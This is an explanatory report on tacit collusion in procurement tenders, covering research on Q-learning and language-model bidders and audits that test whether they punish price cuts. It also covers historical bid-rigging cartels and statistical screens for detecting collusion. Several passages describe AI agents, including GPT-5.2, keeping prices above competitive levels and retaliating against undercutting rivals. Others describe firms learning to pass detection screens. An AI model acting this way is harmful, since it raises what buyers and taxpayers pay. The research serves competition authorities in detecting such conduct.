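A buyer that takes the lower of two bids gains from the differences between them. The lower bid equals the average of the two minus half the gap, and correlated errors shrink the gap. If both bids follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and their correlation is r (no longer the profit figure in Cao and Hu's theory), the gap averages 2s√((1 − r)/π). The buyer can therefore expect to pay

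m − s√((1 − r)/π)

With independent bids this is m − 0.564s. A correlation of 0.053 makes it m − 0.549s, so the buyer pays about 0.015s more.

Suppose that two suppliers' bids for a salt contract average €100,000, with a standard deviation of €5,000.

| Correlation | Expected lowest bid | Extra cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €97,179 | €0 |
| 0.053 (same model, average) | €97,255 | €76 |
| 0.17 (highest developer average) | €97,430 | €251 |
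| 0.5 | €98,005 | €826 |
| 0.77 (as in forecasting) | €98,647 | €1,468 |
| 0.9 | €99,108 | €1,929 |
| 1 (identical bids) | €100,000 | €2,821 |

The measured correlation raises the buyer's price by less than 0.1%. Even identical bids would add only €2,821 if the average bid stayed at €100,000. But if the shared model raised both bids by 22%, as in the posted-price experiment with identical DeepSeek sellers, the buyer would pay over €21,000 more.

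The buyer probably loses less from shared errors than the table suggests, because real suppliers also have different costs, which keep their bids apart even if their errors match perfectly. If all suppliers share the model and every pair has a correlation of 0.053, the buyer loses 2.7% of its gain from taking the lowest bid, however many suppliers there are. Counting two suppliers with the same model as a single bidder would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the measured correlation.

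Correlated errors are not collusion, because neither supplier bids higher to avoid a response from the other. They would appear even in a single tender between firms that never bid against each other again, and two people working from the same outdated cost handbook could produce them too. A screen for bids that move together might still flag them.

Firms may have a reason to choose the same model as their rivals. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* models firms that use algorithms to set individual prices for consumers. In its model, more closely correlated predictions leave consumers worse off, and the more price-sensitive consumers are, the stronger the firms' incentive to accept less accurate predictions in return for coordination. If a supplier chose its rival's model for this reason, and not because it was the best available, the resulting coordination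 would be intentional.

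## Are the high bids enforced by threats, or a by-product of how agents learn?

Both happen in simulations, and prices alone are not enough to tell them apart. Some learning programs respond to a price cut with a price war that makes the cut unprofitable. Others have simply learned to charge high prices and would let a rival undercut them indefinitely. No published experiment appears to have properly tested which of the two occurs when agents bid in repeated tenders.

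How long high bids can last depends on whether threats enforce them or they are only a by-product of learning. Suppose two suppliers with zero costs both bid the reserve price of 1, so each earns 0.5 per tender on average, and then one lowers its bid to 0.9. If the other keeps bidding 1, the undercutter earns 0.9 in every tender from then on, so high bids without retaliation reward whoever undercuts first. If the other responds by bidding 0.1 in the next four tenders, the undercutter gains 0.4 once and then loses at least 0.4 in each of those four tenders.

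The right remedy also depends on whether threats or learning keep the bids high. Hiding the bids may weaken threats, but it could prolong high bids that are a by-product of learning, since the Q-learning bidders studied by Banchio and Skrzypacz competed only after they learned which bids would have won. A newcomer with a better program is more useful when the high bids come from learning, because it can profit from undercutting them without starting a price war.

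### Evidence that agents punish price cuts

The best-known evidence comes from posted prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs sell similar products in the market that Fish and colleagues later used for language models. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. Prices usually settled well above the competitive level of 1.47. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, after which both programs resumed their learned strategies.

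When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whether the forced cut was large or small. The two then gradually returned to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the program that made the forced cut ended up worse off, by 3 to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

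After a small price cut, both programs cut prices further before raising them again, which would not happen if prices just drifted back to their resting point. The programs also came close to competitive pricing when the researchers removed either their memory or most of the weight they gave to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, they captured only 16% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12%. Programs that gave future profits much more weight captured over 80%.

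The evidence is less direct for language models. Fish and colleagues reset their posted-price runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Both kinds of trial also erased some of the agent's other notes, but the erasure alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

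The worry about price wars therefore affects prices, although the agents seldom name it explicitly. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans contained the phrase "price war" or "pricing war". The experiment does not show whether the rival would have started a price war. An agent that wrongly expects retaliation will keep its price high, and a bolder agent could take its customers.

Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in the price records. When a rival's previous price had been 1 lower, an agent's price was about 0.10 lower with the prompt that stressed profit and 0.02 lower with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. This pattern is consistent with punishment, but a seller that cared only about today's profit would also lower its price after a rival did, because its own most profitable price had fallen.

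### High prices that nobody enforces

A program with no memory of past bids cannot punish a rival for an earlier bid. Such programs can still keep bids high. The Q-learning bidders in the advertising simulation did so because their estimates were out of date.

In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) examines whether firms would choose settings that avoid this outcome. Two firms each choose how often their memoryless Q-learning program experiments, and the programs then play against each other indefinitely. The model covers first-price auctions in which both bidders value the item equally, which are exactly equivalent to tenders between suppliers with the same fixed cost. Whenever neither firm wants to change its setting, both earn more than they would in the competitive equilibrium of a single auction.

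In simulations of posted prices and the prisoner's dilemma, a program that experimented more discovered sooner that undercutting was profitable and could exploit a rival that learned more slowly. Firms therefore had their programs experiment more than was best for the firms jointly. This reduced the excess profit but did not eliminate it.

Learning can act as a slow form of punishment. Conjeaud describes Q-learning as leaving room for cooperation but settling on uncooperative actions when a rival abuses it. The earlier Q-learning supplier bid 4/6 and needed seven straight losses before it tried something else. A rival that undercut it at 3/6 would earn an extra 1/6 in each of those seven tenders. If both suppliers then bid 3/6, the rival would earn 1/12 less per tender than when both bid 4/6. Ignoring discounting, that lower price would have to last 14 tenders to cancel the rival's gain.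 Whether such a response enforces the high price therefore depends on how fast the program learns and how long the lower price lasts.

### Two sensible strategies and a high price

In the examples so far, at least one program either punishes price cuts or fails to find a profitable one. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when no program does either. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covered this line of research for a wider audience.

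The main model is close to a tender. Two sellers have no costs, the one with the lower price takes all the demand, and the buyer will pay up to 1. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The other draws its price at random from the same fixed distribution in every round, so it cannot respond to its rival.

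A procurement example shows how this keeps bids high. Supplier A bids exactly 1 in 37% of tenders and otherwise bids at random between 0.37 and 1, with odds chosen so that its bid exceeds any level p in that range with probability 0.37/p. If supplier B bids p, it wins with probability 0.37/p and so earns 0.37 on average, whatever p is. If A adjusts its odds slightly, a bid just below 1 becomes B's best choice, and B's algorithm learns to make it.

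B then wins the 37% of tenders in which A bids 1, and A wins the others at an average price of about 0.58, so each agent earns about 0.37 per tender. The buyer pays 0.74 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. This average matches the figure that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically for the general case.

Neither supplier can do noticeably better by switching to another strategy for the whole series of tenders. In any single tender, A could bid just below B and win almost 1, but it holds back because B's algorithm would gradually learn to bid lower if A did this regularly. B makes no comparable sacrifice because it already bids as profitably as it can against A.

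Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to the word "collusion" because it requires at least two parties whose choices keep the price up, and here only A behaves uncompetitively. The buyer still overpays. Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a seller like A, which manipulates its rival, from one that prices naively, and concludes that both need regulating.

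Suppliers may not easily arrive at such a pair of strategies. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices converge to the competitive level when both sellers in this market use common no-regret methods. In their model, each seller also sees the other's full price distribution after every round, whereas a supplier in a real tender would see at most its rival's bid.

### Forcing one agent to cheat

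Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, turned the forced price cut into a test that also works for language models. Their audit has five steps:

1. Let the agents run until there is a history of prices, then save the state of the market.
2. Copy the market, including each agent's notes and history and all the random draws to come.
3. In the copy, replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period.
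4. Let both versions continue, and compare the rival's prices in the copy with its prices in the undisturbed version.
5. Compare the cheating agent's profits in the two versions over the next several periods.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has followed the whole cut, which is a response of 1. In this market, a seller that cared only about current profit would follow 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. A response counts as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that, and the cut should also have been unprofitable for the seller forced to make it.

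Sharing the random draws matters because language models vary their answers even when nothing has changed. When Tran and Yu copied a market without forcing a cut, models run on their own machines gave the same answer in both versions 94 to 98% of the time. Models they reached through OpenAI's servers did so only 23 to 45% of the time, which made those results noisier. They also checked that the audit caught agents instructed to punish. For comparison, they ran versions of some agents that considered only current profit.

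The audit was applied to the posted-price market and to a financial market in which informed traders can earn more jointly by trading less aggressively. In the posted-price market, Q-learning programs punished cheating by answering a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the cheater lost money. In the financial market, the programs' restraint took them 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, but the rival never reacted when one of them cheated, and cheating was profitable.

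The restraint in trading came from a bias in learning. Random price movements sometimes made an aggressive order look bad, and a program that abandoned the order rarely tried it again, so its estimate stayed wrong. The excess restraint disappeared when the programs updated their estimates for all possible orders at once. The same learning method can therefore produce enforced high prices in one market and accidental ones in another, so finding that bidders use Q-learning would not show whether threats enforce high bids in procurement.

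### What language models learn from their rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models in the pricing market, mostly a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Some models trained against copies of themselves, while others trained against a program that copied the model's last price or a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods. A costly price war was the only way to stop the cheater, and it worked only for a while. After training, the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and ran the audit.

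The table shows typical results, with profit scaled from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). The forced cut was 10%, except for Q-learning, where it was the most profitable cut for one period.

| Agents in the pricing market | Profit | Rival's response | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 86% | 1.30 | No |
| Small model trained against copies of itself | 10% | 0.00 | No |
| Small model trained against a price copier | 96% | 0.00 | Yes |
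| Small model trained against a cheater (first run) | 96% | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 27% | 1.01 | Unclear |

Models that trained against copies of themselves ignored their rivals. They added 0.50 to their cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, so a rival could gain little by undercutting them. They had learned to add a fixed amount rather than to compete. When the researchers multiplied all money amounts by ten, the models still added about 0.50, although the competitive markup had risen to 4.73.

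Models that trained against the price copier learned that cutting prices was unprofitable, because the copier always matched the cut. Two such models paired together both charged twice their cost, though each would have let the other undercut it without retaliating. Models that trained against the cheater learned to match its cuts, and in the first run two copies paired together also charged twice their cost. Because almost every price in the two markets was the same, only the forced cut revealed that the pair trained against the cheater would retaliate and the other pair would not.

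The enforcement was fragile. Copies of the cheater-trained model enforced high prices in four of nine training runs that differed only in their random seeds, and two of those four only narrowly passed the test for enforcement. With only nine runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79%. Even in the first run, bid cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

None of the nine runs learned the price war that would have stopped the cheater, even though it would have earned more than matching. The models tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn that it worked. When the researchers inserted price wars into one in ten responses during training, all four models trained this way learned to use them. Q-learning programs, which tried every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

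Suppliers are more likely to use a ready-made model with instructions than to train their own. Of nine such models in the pricing market, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but not when instructed to consider only current profit. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Sessions lasted 100 periods, compared with 300 in the main experiments of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at the end of two sessions.

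These results weaken the earlier evidence about price wars. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses and never retaliated. A model based only on current profit also reproduced the link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price, so that link cannot prove punishment. But Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so its high prices in the original experiments may or may not have had a real threat behind them.

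### Running the test on repeated tenders

The audit would need some changes for procurement. A researcher would first run the suppliers' agents through a long series of simulated tenders, with the buyer disclosing exactly what a real buyer would. The researcher would then copy the simulation, and the copy would have to share every later cost, reserve price and tie-breaking draw with the original. In one version, the researcher would replace one supplier's bid with a winning bid just below its rival's, having seen the rival's upcoming bid in the other version. Both versions would run for a dozen or more further tenders.

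The rival's response would have to be judged against a different benchmark in a tender. In the pricing market, a short-sighted seller follows less than half of a price cut because it keeps some customers even when it is more expensive. In a tender with fixed costs, a short-sighted supplier that expects its rival to bid 0.9 again will bid just under 0.9. It follows the whole cut and slightly more, so a response of 1, which means matching the full cut, would not be evidence of punishment.

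The result would be easier to interpret if costs changed independently from tender to tender. A supplier could then learn nothing about its rival's cost this month from a low bid last month, and a short-sighted supplier with a settled view of how its rival bids would have no reason to change its own bidding. If the rival bid lower in the copy than in the original at the same cost, it would be either punishing the undercut or still learning. Running the test once with learning switched off and once with it on would help to tell these apart.

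Matching a cut is also a much weaker threat in a tender. Suppose two suppliers with zero costs split the work at a bid of 1, and one drops to 0.99 and stays there. It earns 0.99 instead of 0.5 in the first tender. If its rival matches the new bid from then on, it earns 0.495 per tender, only 0.005 less than before, so losing the 0.49 it gained would take 98 tenders. The matching that GPT-5.2 and the cheater-trained models learned would not deter such a cut. To enforce high bids, a supplier has to respond with a bid far below the undercut, so the test should include small cuts as well as large ones.

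A single forced bid could also miss a supplier that punishes only after several losses. Repeating the test with longer spells of undercutting would catch this, and varying the disclosure rules would show how much information the rival needs before it responds. A competition authority could not do this with live tenders, because it cannot copy the market or make a supplier submit a bid it did not choose. It would need the suppliers' agents and a simulated market to run them in.

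Tai studied the setting closest to a tender but did not force any undercuts. Tai instead published what the two Q-learning suppliers had learned to do after each pair of previous bids in one of the 100 runs. If both had bid 4/6 and the second then undercut to 3/6, the first would bid 1/6 in the next tender. A supplier that only expected another bid of 3/6 would do best by bidding 2/6, so a bid of 1/6 is lower than short-sighted competition would require.

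The punishment would also be harsh enough to deter the undercut. The second supplier would gain 1/6 by winning alone at 3/6. In the next tender, it could earn at most 1/12, by matching the first supplier's bid of 1/6, instead of its usual 1/3. At Tai's discount factor of 0.95, that loss of 1/4 is worth about 0.24 today. This exceeds the gain of about 0.17, even if both suppliers returned to 4/6 immediately afterwards.

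But this is one entry among 49 for one supplier in one run. Once bids have settled, a supplier rarely makes the random bid that would lead to this situation, so the entry may largely reflect early tenders in which the rival was bidding at random. With so many entries, a few could resemble punishment by chance. The entry also shows only the first reply, and what follows depends on the other supplier too. Tai therefore calls the evidence only suggestive.

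The missing test would be simple to run because, with learning and random bids switched off, the two sets of learned responses determine every later bid. A researcher could start each of the 100 runs from a forced undercut, follow the bids until they settled again, and add up the profits. Calvano and colleagues did the equivalent for posted prices in 1,000 runs. Until someone does it for tenders, Tai's simulation is evidence that Q-learning suppliers can end up bidding high, but only weak evidence that they punish undercutting.

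## What did human bid-rigging cartels do, and what did their bids look like?

The human cartels on record kept bids high by communicating. Their members met, shared prices and agreed on who would win, and some also paid the losers or threatened to cut off members who cheated. This is explicit collusion, whereas AI agents colluding tacitly would not need to communicate. But these cartels provide the best record of real bids known to be rigged, and researchers use it to test screens for detecting collusion.

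### Incumbents who kept winning in Ohio

Ohio's school districts choose a milk supplier before each school year. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015), executives of two dairies confessed in 1993 to rigging these contracts in the southwest of the state. The dairy that had supplied a district the year before kept the contract, and the others submitted deliberately high bids where needed. An incumbent that lost its district would know at once that a rival had broken the agreement. Collusion was also easier because milk is the same whoever sells it, new competitors rarely appeared, and the dairies' executives often met socially.

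Ohio sued 13 dairies on behalf of 451 school districts, and the case settled before trial. In *Ohio School Milk Markets*, Porter and Zona (1999) compared dairies around Cincinnati with a control group and estimated that collusion had raised prices by about 6.5%, roughly the cost of shipping the milk 50 miles.

Incumbents often win under competition too, for instance because their plant is nearest. Chassang and Kawai therefore look at contracts that a dairy narrowly won or lost, since luck should decide these under competition. Outside Cincinnati, incumbents made up about 50% of the narrow winners and 43% of the narrow losers. Around Cincinnati, they made up roughly 75 to 85% of the narrow winners and 20% of the narrow losers.

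*Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (Imhof, 2017) describes another sign of collusion that Porter and Zona found. The colluding dairies bid lower for distant districts than for nearby ones, although distant deliveries cost more. Presumably they colluded on nearby contracts and faced competition for distant ones.

### Losing bids that ignored cost

A paving firm with idle crews and a depot near the job can do the work cheaply, so under competition it should tend to bid low. Porter and Zona tested this in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (1993), using highway paving contracts on Long Island, where some bidders belonged to a ring. According to Imhof, bids from firms outside the ring varied with distance and spare capacity as expected, but the ranking of the ring's cover bids was unrelated to either.

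Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes in *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) how, between 2013 and 2018, ten demolition and asbestos-removal firms rigged bids for 19 contracts worth more than £150 million in total. One firm sent a rival its own pricing document with the instruction to "go some 8% to 10% above this", and told another to go 10 to 12% above. A losing bid made this way reflects the winner's costs plus a fixed percentage, not what the job would have cost the firm that submitted it.

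Five of the firms arranged for the winner to compensate the designated losers. One payment exceeded £500,000, and some firms wrote false invoices to hide the payments. The CMA fined the ten firms more than £60 million in 2023.

### Bids bunched together in Ticino

Road builders in Ticino, a Swiss canton, had colluded on and off since the 1950s. Compliance weakened in the mid-1990s, and by 1998 a price war had brought some firms close to bankruptcy. At the end of that year, the builders wrote down a new agreement they called the convention. From January 1999 to the end of March 2005, every road-building firm in the canton took part, and they rigged every road contract.

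The firms in the cartel Imhof describes met every week, and absentees could lose future contracts under the cartel's convention. At each meeting the firms announced all new public contracts and any private ones above 20,000 francs. They chose a winner for each contract mainly by who had free capacity, then by who was closest and who specialised in that kind of work, and they decided disputes by secret ballot. The chosen firm revealed the price it had calculated, and the firms then settled both the winning bid and the cover bids. Every cover bid had to be justifiable item by item, in case an official asked.

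The winners paid the losers nothing. With between 21 and 45 public road contracts a year, a firm that let another win this week could expect its own turn fairly soon. A firm that refused to cooperate risked losing its asphalt supply, which was a harsher threat than losing its turns. Hot asphalt has to reach the road within about an hour and a half of mixing, and it can make up 50 to 80% of the price of paving work. Twelve of the road builders owned the two largest mixing plants, which had 80% of the canton's capacity, and the convention forbade selling asphalt to outsiders.

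Local politicians who thought prices were too high went to the Swiss competition authority, COMCO. It found that road-building prices had kept rising in Ticino in 2002 while they fell in the rest of the country. The cartel then reported itself in time to escape a new law introducing fines, which would have totaled about 30 million francs.

After the cartel collapsed, prices fell to 25 to 30% below the engineers' estimates. *Screening for bid rigging in road construction* (Karagök and Müller, 2024), a presentation by two COMCO officials, puts the cartel's average effect on prices at 35%. Removing a 35% overcharge lowers a price by 26%, so the two figures are compatible if the engineers' estimates had risen to the cartel's level, as Imhof suggests they gradually did.

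Bids in Ticino were closer together during the cartel than after it. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean) had a median of 3.1% during the cartel and 8.1% afterwards. Imhof attributes the narrow spread to the cartel eliminating low bids while cover bidders could not bid much higher without making officials suspicious. During the price war of 1998, the spread had been about as wide as it was after the cartel collapsed.

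### The ring that hid its winning bid

In the Japanese town of Kumatori, more than 20 small and medium-sized contractors belonged to a trade association that shared out the town's building work. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) reconstructs the ring from court documents. The members took turns winning, in an order meant to even out their work. The town kept its reserve price secret, but the designated winner would ask officials for the engineers' estimate. In 158 tenders for which residents later sought damages, the winning bid averaged 96.7% of the reserve price and was usually close to that, even though about ten firms bid each time.

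Taking turns evened out the number of contracts better than their value. Nine larger local firms each won between 4 and 12 of these tenders, but revenue from them ranged from 48 million to 759 million yen per firm. Most of the 759 million yen came from a single contract, which strained the ring's discipline.

That contract, to rebuild a public housing block in 2006, was about 17 times the usual size. The head of the association wanted it for his own company, Imakatsu Construction, and took precautions against the other four invited bidders. An employee of the association collected their copies of the building plans straight after the town's briefing and kept them until the day before the tender, so the bidders could not work out their own costs. The association's vice-director prepared their cost breakdowns for them. He normally gave out instructions two days before a tender, but this time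 he waited until the day of the tender, when he showed each bidder a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen without telling them what Imakatsu would bid.

Imakatsu won with a bid of 630 million yen. The other bidders bid 705, 707, 710 and 723 million. Imakatsu could have bid nearly 75 million more and still been the lowest, but a rival that expected it to do so could have bid 690 million and won the job.

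Kawai and colleagues show why secrecy is worth so much to a ring. Suppose a job costs 500 million yen, the reserve price is 600 million, and a designated loser would forfeit future profits worth 40 million if it cheated. If the losers know the winning bid, any bid above 540 million is worth undercutting, so the winner has to stop there. Now let the winner draw its bid at random and keep it secret. A loser that cheats with a bid b (in millions) earns b − 500 if it wins, so the ring can deter it by choosing the odds so that

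probability that b wins × (b − 500) = 40

A cheating bid of 560 million then wins two-thirds of the time, and one of 580 million wins half the time. Either way, the cheater gains 40 million on average and loses 40 million in future profits. The winner's bid averages about 577 million, so the winner's profit nearly doubles, from 40 million to 77 million. In the researchers' model of the actual ring, secrecy raised profits by up to 56%.

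The scheme needs a go-between to check that the winner followed the draw, because the winner always prefers to bid at the top of its range. With three or more firms, the losers can replace the go-between by privately sending the winner random numbers and revealing them after the tender, but this still requires the firms to communicate. The scheme also depends on the buyer publishing the losing bids, as does any scheme in which a cheater can lose the tender.

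News of a police investigation broke in October 2007. A court sentenced the association's head to 18 months in prison and three others to between 10 and 14 months. Town officials showed little interest in recovering money from earlier contracts until residents sued the mayor. The court ordered the town to claim about 375 million yen from 23 firms.

The housing bids have a coefficient of variation of about 5%, roughly midway between Ticino's cartel and competitive medians, because Imakatsu's bid was far below the other four. The four losing bids alone have a coefficient of about 1%. Fear of cheating had widened the gap below them, so looking for a low overall spread would have been a poor way to detect collusion in this tender. The turn-taking is visible only across a series of tenders, where the winner tends to be a firm that has not won much lately.

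### A verdict from 2026

Cartels still use these methods. In August 2026 a federal jury in Oklahoma City convicted Sioux Erosion Control, its vice president and one of its estimators of fixing prices and rigging bids for erosion control at road-building sites. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the conspiracy targeted more than $100 million in publicly funded contracts between 2017 and 2023. The firms divided the state into regions, and each firm bid deliberately high or not at all outside its own. Four other people had already pleaded guilty in the same investigation.

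If a cartel divides a market by region, the data would probably show firms bidding low on one side of a regional border and high on the other. Transport costs can produce a similar pattern under competition, but the borders are rarely sharp.

### How much depended on talk?

Not everything that these cartels did by talking requires talk. The table sets their methods beside what suppliers could use if they never communicated.

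| Task | What the cartels did | What silent suppliers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the winner | Voted in Ticino, took turns in Kumatori | Last year's winner, or a simple turn |
| Set the price | Held meetings, asked officials for the estimate | A published reserve price, past winning bids |
| Lose convincingly | Dictated cover bids | Any higher bid, or none |
| Notice cheating | Looked at the opened bids | The same bids, if the buyer publishes them |
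| Compensate losers | Made payments, promised later contracts | Later contracts only |
| Deter outsiders | Refused to sell them asphalt | Very low bids |

Ohio's rule is the easiest to follow without talking, because everyone knows who won last year, nobody has to report a cost, and a dairy that stays out of its rivals' districts can hope that they will do the same. The Ohio dairies talked anyway. Ticino's rule would be nearly impossible to follow without meetings, because it depended on how busy each firm was that week. Kumatori's ordinary rotation falls in between, but the secret winning bid depended on private instructions.

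Payments seem to matter less than the laboratory results suggested. They made the greatest difference in experiments where strangers met once, but the Ticino firms met every week for six years and relied on future contracts instead of payments.

Ticino also comes close to a test of whether experienced firms can keep colluding without talking. In 2005 the same companies faced the same buyer, knew what the cartel price had been and remembered the price war of 1998. Officials still recorded every bid at the opening. Yet as soon as the meetings ended, prices dropped and the bids spread out. The test is imperfect because the firms had just confessed and now risked fines, which would have made them cautious about bidding high. There were also about 17 regular bidders, far more than the two or three for which silent coordination is most plausible.

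Talking also let the firms coordinate quickly. The spread of bids in Ticino fell in the same month the convention took effect, and the firms rigged about 175 public contracts over the next six years. The Q-learning suppliers in Tai's simulation needed 100,000 tenders to reach their high bids. Bidders built on language models learn faster, but in the experiments without messages they also had to find a common price by trying one and watching the response.

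When software has been used in bid rigging, people had usually coordinated first. The Russian waste companies in the Murmansk case had an oral agreement, and their auction robots bid in open auctions, not sealed ones. American lawsuits over pricing software concern rents and hotel rooms. In one, according to Morrison Foerster, Atlantic City hotels allegedly fed private data into a shared platform and mostly followed its recommendations. There appears to be no decided case in which software chose the bids in a sealed tender.

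### Only the cartels that were caught

Research cited by the CMA suggests that authorities detect fewer than one cartel in five, and the ones they find are unlikely to be typical. Executives confessed in Ohio, and in Ticino the whole cartel turned itself in. Chassang and Kawai describe leniency, the lighter treatment offered to firms that come forward, as the main source of usable evidence on cartels in the United States. A scheme with weekly meetings, written rules and false invoices produces far more potential witnesses and documents than two firms that follow a simple rule and seldom speak.

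Another reason bidders that never communicate are missing from the record is that prosecutors have to prove an agreement. Purely tacit collusion would not lead to a conviction for bid rigging even if somebody noticed it. So the fact that every convicted cartel communicated is weak evidence that high bids require communication. The drop in prices in Ticino is better evidence, because bids there were still recorded after the bidders stopped communicating.

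A company that confesses to bid rigging may not disclose every project it rigged. *Baukartell*, from Austria's competition authority (BWB), describes a construction cartel that lasted more than 15 years and covered thousands of projects. The builder Strabag cooperated in return for a reduced fine, set at €45 million in 2021. Global Construction Review's *Strabag cartel fine more than trebles to €146m after leniency status unravels* reports that investigators later found three more projects Strabag had failed to disclose, and that a Vienna court raised the fine in March 2026. A researcher who had treated all of Strabag's undisclosed projects as competitive would have misclassified some rigged bids.

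The traces can also mislead. COMCO uncovered another road-building cartel, in the See-Gaster region, after screening bid data, and a cartel found that way is bound to show the pattern that the screen detects. Firms can also learn to avoid such patterns. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, told randomly selected Japanese firms that there was evidence that they had rigged bids. Afterwards the firms' bids passed the test that had exposed them, but the researchers concluded that the firms had probably kept colluding.

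## How do statistical screens work, and how accurate are they?

A screen measures a pattern in tender data that is more common under collusion than under competition, and flags the tenders or firms where it appears. When researchers train and test a screen on the same cartel, it can classify more than nine in ten contracts correctly. On cartels absent from its training data, it classifies about seven in ten correctly, and most of the flags could be false alarms because most tenders are probably competitive. Competitive suppliers almost never fail some stricter tests, but those tests need data on many tenders won by narrow margins.

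The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) distinguishes structural screens, which identify markets where a cartel could easily form, from behavioural screens, which detect signs that one has formed. A structural screen flags every market with few suppliers and high barriers to entry, whether or not the suppliers collude. An authority can use it to choose where to apply behavioural screens, which are the subject of nearly all recent research.

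### How far apart are the bids?

The simplest behavioural screens describe the spread of bids in one tender. One is the coefficient of variation (standard deviation over mean), which was much lower in Ticino during the cartel than afterwards. Another, relative distance, compares the winner's lead with the spread among the losers:

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

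The table applies both to two tenders with three bids each. In the second, the losers have submitted cover bids.

| | Independent bids | Winner with cover bids |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 106, 113 | 100, 104, 105 |
| Standard deviation of all bids | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 6 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 4.95 | 0.71 |
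| Relative distance | 1.2 | 5.7 |

Cover bids based on the winner's price tend to bunch together, which lowers the coefficient of variation. Bidders also set them far enough above the winning bid that none wins by mistake. Both the bunching and this gap raise the relative distance.

The two statistics can disagree. In the Kumatori housing tender, the coefficient of variation was an unremarkable 5%, but the relative distance was 9.3, because the winner's lead was more than nine times the spread among the losers. But relative distance needs at least two losing bids, so it can't be used in a tender with only two suppliers.

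Neither statistic measures the price level. If every supplier raised its bid by 35%, the mean, the gaps and the standard deviations would all rise by 35%, so both statistics would stay the same. To detect the overcharge itself, an authority has to compare bids with something outside the tender, such as the buyer's cost estimate or prices in another region.

A single tender is also weak evidence of collusion. Suppose three suppliers bid competitively and their costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, as in the earlier competitive benchmark. Their bids are then evenly spread too, and in one tender out of five the gap between the two lowest bids is at least four times the gap between the two highest, as it is with bids of 100, 104 and 105. The probability of this happening by chance in ten tenders in a row is about one in ten million. Costs might still explain the pattern, since one firm could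 have consistently lower costs than two similar rivals.

Bidders outside the cartel can hide the pattern altogether. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) points out that their competitive bids distort the signal. If an independent fourth supplier bids 112 in the tender with cover bids, the coefficient of variation rises from 2.6% to 4.7% and the relative distance falls from 5.7 to 0.9, which is lower than in the competitive tender.

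Another descriptive screen counts the zeros at the end of a bid, on the theory that designated winners choose round numbers to avoid misunderstandings with their partners. A further screen flags sudden price changes that costs and demand cannot explain, since these may mark the start or end of a cartel.

### Training a model on convicted cartels

Researchers can use machine learning to find which combinations of statistics separate contracts they believe to be rigged from those they believe to be competitive, instead of choosing one statistic and a threshold. A common method is the random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees from different parts of the data and combines their predictions.

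In *Public procurement cartels* (2025), Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues assembled the largest such collection, with 73 proven cartels from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. They labelled 6,548 contracts that convicted firms won during the cartel period as collusive, and 9,068 that the same firms won afterwards as competitive. Most of these countries do not publish losing bids, so their model could not use the coefficient of variation. It used other signs, including the number of bids on each contract, the price relative to the buyer's estimate, the number of different buyers and markets a firm served, and whether the winner used subcontractors.

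The researchers tested the model on increasingly difficult tasks, and the table shows all results for the random forest. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen collusive contract as riskier than a randomly chosen competitive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-alarm rate is the share of competitive contracts that the model flags.

| Contracts to classify | Accuracy | Ranking score | False-alarm rate |
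|---|---|---|---|
| More contracts from cartels in the training data | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Contracts from unseen cartels | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
| Contracts from an unseen country | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

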